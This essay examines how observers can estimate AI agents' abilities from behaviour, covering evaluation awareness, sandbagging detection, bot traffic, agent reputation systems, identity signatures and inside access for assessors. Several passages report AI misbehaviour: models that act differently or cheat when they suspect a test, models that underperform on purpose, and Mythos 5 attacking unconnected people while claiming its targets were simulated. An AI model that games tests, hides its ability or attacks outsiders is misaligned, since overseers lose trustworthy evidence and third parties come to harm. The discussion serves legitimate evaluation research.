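Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences.

If agents act differently when they suspect a test, passive observation may give better evidence of what they are like than an announced test. Findings are mixed on whether they do, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

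*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect. A false belief about scoring had a similar influence on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

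Claude Fable 5.2 may react more strongly to being told that it is in a benchmark. When peralice added a sentence saying that one environment that invited cheating was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

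AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

The 96% figure does not show that the model believed it was in a test, acted differently as a result or hid any ability. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because that would require the same figure for real use. If the model had the same thought in 5% of real sessions, the thought would be about 19 times as common in tests, but at 90% it would be almost equally common in both and so would be little evidence of a test.

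Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2 were scored as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic does not report in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

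The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use. Beam mentioned being in a test about as often in most of the safety tests as it did with real users. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The developers add that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Some agents suspect a test even when real people are involved. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written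 suspicion may therefore have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause.

Someone who watches an agent on a public site can't assume that the agent believes the situation is real. If it suspects tests everywhere, it behaves no more naturally there than in a formal test, so formal tests would predict its public behaviour quite well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes a similar argument about suspicion that comes from the task itself, since the same task would also arouse suspicion in real use.

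### Signs of hidden ability

An observer who suspects sandbagging can look for failures on tasks that should be easy. Clinicians use a strict version of this idea with patients who may be feigning an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get about 25 right, and has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

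*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried the clinical test on small language models instructed to underperform. The test did not work, because the models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B picked option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. Such lopsided choices may be a useful sign of deliberate underperformance. Both methods need many multiple-choice questions, which forum accounts seldom answer.

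Inconsistency across tasks is a less reliable sign, because language models are uneven even when they perform as well as they can, as OpenAI's results in programming and chess showed. In the auditing game, the testers accused all three honest models, partly because they paid attention to odd behaviour. Inconsistency is stronger evidence when several accounts run on the same model and face the same questions, as Westwood's personas did. The best result among them is then the best guide to the model's knowledge, but the observer first has to establish that the accounts share a model.

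A more general reply is that most operators want their agents to succeed, and AISI's models even cheated to pass. If only one strong agent in twenty hides its ability, a failure on the earlier task still favours "weak" by about 4 to 1, not much less than if none did. This argument works best where success is rewarded, as in a trading contest or a rated game, and badly in surveys, where an agent benefits from looking ordinary. An observer can rarely check what an operator wants, so the argument depends on guessing the operator's motives correctly.

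Comparing a model with related models has had mixed results. It exposed open refusals when Claude Opus 4.8 stated far fewer rare facts than the older Opus 4.6. It worked less well against concealed failure. In the auditing game, the testers compared the suspect models with a weaker model they knew to be honest, but still made mistakes.

Training each suspected model on a single correct answer to a question from the test was the most effective method in that game. It restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging as well, so a higher score afterwards was not proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without such training. The method requires permission to train the model, so developers can use it but forum moderators cannot.

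## Does estimating ability from behaviour become central as agents reach human level?

Hernández-Orallo predicted in 2013 that people would take more interest in estimating ability from behaviour as bots neared and passed human intelligence. There may be demand for such estimates even when agents can easily defeat them. By late 2026 the best agents outperform most people at many kinds of work, so signs of the predicted interest should already be visible. But an observer can ask an agent to identify itself, or rely on someone who has examined its model at the developer's offices, and either might make an estimate from behaviour unnecessary.

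### More agents, and less to look up

Websites get more automated visitors than they did in 2013. In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people and now made 57.4% of requests for web content, according to PPC Land. He had expected this in 2027. Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear overstate the change in *Content Independence Day, one year on* when they write that bots make up more than half of all internet traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* uses Cloudflare's public data to put bots at 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter, up from 30.1% a year earlier. This share is probably lower because it also counts requests for images and scripts, which a person's browser fetches along with each page and many bots skip.

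Most of these bots only copy pages, so a site owner has little reason to wonder how capable they are. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were made to collect training data for AI.

Agents that act for a user are a small but fast-growing part of AI bot traffic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports figures from DataDome, which sells bot protection. DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from AI-driven browsers in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September, compared with nearly 25 billion from all AI bots that quarter. A third of the September requests came from Meta's personal agent, Muse, which became fully available on the 22nd. In a sample of Muse's requests, 8.9% reached sensitive pages. Most of those pages were forms, and only about 1.7% of the sample went to login,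 payment, account creation or shopping cart pages.

DataDome's Jerome Segura advises organisations to check an agent's identity, understand its intent and decide what it may do, but he does not mention its ability. The growth in traffic is therefore good evidence that people want to detect and identify agents, but weak evidence that they want to know how capable the agents are.

A better argument for the prediction is that identifying an agent's model and looking up its test results works less well for the strongest models. Some solve every problem on a test, as OpenAI's did at the ICPC programming finals, so their scores put no upper limit on their ability. Others have no public scores because developers use them internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access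 to their most capable internal models. Outsiders can encounter such a model without warning. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so the company could not have found a published score even if it had identified the model correctly. Until the developer comes forward, the victim of such an attack can judge the agents only by their behaviour.

### Choosing an agent for a task

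People and agents that delegate work to other agents also need to know what those agents can do. Hernández-Orallo suggested using estimates of ability to choose members of mixed teams. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a system for such choices. It defines trust as the delegator's belief that an agent can carry out a particular task as intended, and reputation as the agent's public, verifiable history. An agent with an excellent reputation may still not be trusted with a high-stakes task.

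Under the proposal, a delegator keeps dividing a job until it can check the result of each part. Agents and people then bid for the parts. The delegator compares the bids, checks certificates of the bidders' skills and agrees a contract that covers monitoring. During the work, it keeps revising its estimate of the agent's chance of success, and it can give the task to another agent if necessary. Agents with a poor reputation face spending limits and compulsory oversight, while those with a good one work more freely. The delegator skips most of these steps for small, low-risk tasks, because the checks could cost more than the task is worth.

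The simplest form of reputation is a permanent public ledger of completed tasks, with their outcomes, costs and deadlines. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy work. Suppose one agent has an ability of 0 and accepts only tasks of difficulty −3, while another has an ability of 2 and accepts tasks of difficulty 2. The item response theory formula, with a slope of 1, gives the first agent a success rate of 95% and the second 50%. But on a task of difficulty 1, the first would succeed 27% of the time and the second 73%. A delegator who compared recorded success rates would choose the wrong agent, so the ledger also has to record how hard each task was.

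The paper considers two alternatives. Other agents or organisations could issue signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents, but the delegator has to judge the issuer. Or a score could reflect how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules. This requires access to the agent's reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it is doing.

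A public reputation system for agents already exists. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Anyone can register an agent, and clients can publish scores for its work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and feedback record up to 13 May.

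| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of publishing a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

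Owners cannot rate their own agents, but they can easily create other accounts to do so. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting the influence of such accounts, a single top score lifts the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. More than 98% of the feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader cannot tell whether the reviewer ever used the agent.

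The scores also measure different things. One reviewer may rate how often a service is online and another how often it succeeds, so the average of their scores means little. ERC-8004 includes a separate registry for independent checks of agents' work, which would be more useful, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three blockchains.

The system gathered over 150,000 feedback records in a few months, but so many of the reviewers appear to be fake that the records are better evidence of operators wanting their agents to look reliable than of interest in judging unknown agents. The system's designers did see a need for such judgments, as predicted, but its users have not yet produced usable estimates of ability.

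### Asking agents to identify themselves

If a website's operators know who is responsible for an agent, they may not need to infer much from its behaviour. Many automated visitors already state a name, such as ChatGPT-User, but anyone can copy it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how an agent can prove which provider it comes from. The provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature, which only a holder of the private key could have produced.

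In late 2026 the specification for this was still a working draft, dated 1 September, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* had listed a standards-track specification as a milestone for April. Of the 30 agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, which is a simpler form of identification, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

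Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't show which model is running or how able it is. But it would let a website recognise the same signer on later visits, and it could link an agent's records on different sites, which would make observational estimates easier. The link would be imprecise, since a provider may use one address for all its customers and several models. The provider could also abandon the address for a new one.

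A rival draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would remove even this link. A website could admit the bots it wants, and limit how many requests they make, without connecting a request to a particular sender. That would be enough to control traffic, but the website would have no history from which to estimate a bot's ability.

Agents also have a reason not to declare themselves, because some sites refuse visitors that identify as AI. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited about 4,700 popular sites under 16 identities, changing only the visitor's stated name. Of the sites that admitted Chrome, 21% refused ChatGPT-User, 5.7% refused an unknown bot and 0.5% refused Firefox. Changing the same software's stated name from an AI name to Chrome eliminated 61% to 69% of the refusals, depending on the network.

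Anthropic's own page-fetching software, which can prove its identity because it connects from addresses the company publishes, could read 77% of the pages that had refused the researchers' imitation of it. An honest agent from a small operator has no such proof, so it is at a disadvantage to both a large company's agent and an agent that lies about its identity. Signatures could remove the first disadvantage, but they would remove the second only if websites also became better at recognising agents that pose as browsers. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary schemes do not help with browsing agents that choose not to identify themselves.

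Disclosure can also be a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) explains that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider cannot tell whether an agent will meet people, it should design the agent to disclose this wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and national authorities mostly enforce the rules.

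The duty does not cover exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person, so it would not help one agent judge another in a market of agents. It covers open-source AI systems, but not free components that aren't AI systems by themselves. Someone who assembles an agent from such components and runs it anonymously may be hard for any authority to find.

One purpose of the duty is to let people adjust how much they trust the system. Knowing that an account is an AI helps them only a little, because AI agents differ so much in ability. It may help more to know whom the account acts for. If the Rathbun account had named its operator, Shambaugh could have complained to a person and would have had less need to work out what the software could do.

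### Assessors inside the laboratories

Inside access is a stronger alternative to outside observation because it lets assessors answer questions about ability directly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would place assessors with the company. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

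These terms give METR more freedom than it had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Inside access improves an estimate of ability, but evaluators still have to use judgment. Although METR (2026) could read the model's raw reasoning for the Sol evaluation, its measurement on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how it chose to handle the results.

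An assessor with full access can set tasks of known difficulty, vary the instructions and check whether the model is trying. The Decoder reports that METR also wants outside researchers to be able to interview staff and search training data when investigating serious incidents. Someone who only watches an account can do none of these things, so an assessor's findings are a better basis than an estimate from public behaviour for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

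But an assessor's findings are about a model, so a moderator who wants to apply them to an account must first establish that the account runs that model. Even OpenAI at first failed to recognise its own agents at Hugging Face. An assessor at one company also cannot examine another company's models if that company refuses access.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model, but its operator can retrain it, choose its harness and decide how much it may spend, and an assessor at the original developer sees none of this. If the operator does not cooperate, the observer can judge only from the agent's behaviour.

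Some of the work inside the laboratories is also observational. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in most cases nobody had assigned the misbehaviour as a task. Someone who reads an agent's logs after an incident is still judging it by what it happened to do, though with far better records than a public website provides.

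### When every booking succeeds

A further objection is that everyday behaviour reveals less about an agent as its ability grows. Suppose two agents, with abilities of 4 and 8, try to book a flight, a task with a difficulty of −2. With a slope of 1, their chances of success are as follows.

| Task | Agent of ability 4 | Agent of ability 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight (difficulty −2) | 99.75% | 99.995% |
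| A harder task (difficulty 4) | 50% | 98% |
| A very hard task (difficulty 6) | 12% | 88% |

To a customer, both agents appear to succeed every time. The weaker one has a 78% chance of completing 100 bookings without a failure, so a perfect record favours the stronger agent by only about 1.3 to 1, whereas a single success on the very hard task favours the stronger agent by about 7 to 1. An observer would have to watch about 1,200 bookings to have a 95% chance of seeing the weaker agent fail at least once, and by then any failure would more likely be due to a fault on the airline's website than to the agent.

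Item response theory quantifies how much an attempt at a task reveals about an agent's ability. With a slope of 1, this information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. For the weaker agent, a booking provides about 0.0025, so it takes about a hundred bookings to learn as much about that agent as from one task of difficulty 4. For the stronger agent, a booking provides far less information still.

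How an agent books a flight might be better evidence of its ability than whether it succeeds. A more able agent may take fewer steps or recover better when a page fails to load. But the number of steps also depends on the harness, and speed depends on the computers running the model. Once two agents can both handle every ordinary problem, differences in these details will probably reflect their set-up more than their ability.

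Some online work doesn't have this ceiling. In a rated game, stronger players meet stronger opponents, and the same is partly true of markets. Programmers also give better agents harder jobs. Solving an open mathematical problem shows ability that no number of flight bookings could, provided the observer can check the result. A computer can check some proofs, but a person may be unable to judge a business strategy devised by a more able agent.

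The ceiling also doesn't matter to everyone. A traveller only needs to know that the agent can book flights, and a long record of successes is good evidence of that. The two agents differ in what else they could do, such as getting past the airline's security. The airline may want to know about this difference, but it can't learn about it from either agent's bookings.

### Which decisions need an estimate of ability?

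Estimating ability from behaviour has become easier in some ways. Observers have far more records than in 2013, language models can read long logs, and published results for known models can serve as reference points. It has become harder in other ways, because routine tasks reveal less about the best agents and those agents are better able to hide what they can do. Whether an estimate is worth attempting depends on the decision it is for.

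| Decision | What the observer most needs to know | Need for an estimate of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bot may copy a website's pages | Who sent it and for what purpose | None |
| Whether to accept an agent's payment | Whether its user authorised the payment and who is liable | None |
| Whether to pay a survey respondent | Whether the respondent is a person | None |
| Whom to match it with in a game | Its results in that game | Only for that game |
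| Whether to accept its code | Whether the code works and who will answer for it | Small, if the reviewer can check the code |
| Whether to give it work that is hard to check | How well it does work of that kind | A lower limit |
| How to respond when it breaks into a system | What it might do next and who can stop it | An upper limit |

For most of these decisions, identity, intent or accountability matters more than ability. Institutions have set similar priorities. An international standards body is working on signatures for agents, and the EU has made disclosure a legal duty, but neither scheme requires anyone to state how able an agent is. Interest in ability has also grown, particularly among people who want to delegate work to agents or investigate attacks by them. This growth supports Hernández-Orallo's prediction, but it does not make ability estimates central to how people deal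 with agents online.

Estimating ability from behaviour is more promising for delegation than for defence against attacks. A delegator needs a lower limit on ability, which verified successes on similar tasks can provide, and an agent seeking work has a reason to supply that evidence. A company under attack has a harder problem, because it needs an upper limit and the intruder has no reason to cooperate. The company can avoid estimating the intruder's ability by preparing for an attacker as capable as the best public model. This wastes money if the intruder is a simple script, and it may still not be enough if the intruder runs on an unreleased model.
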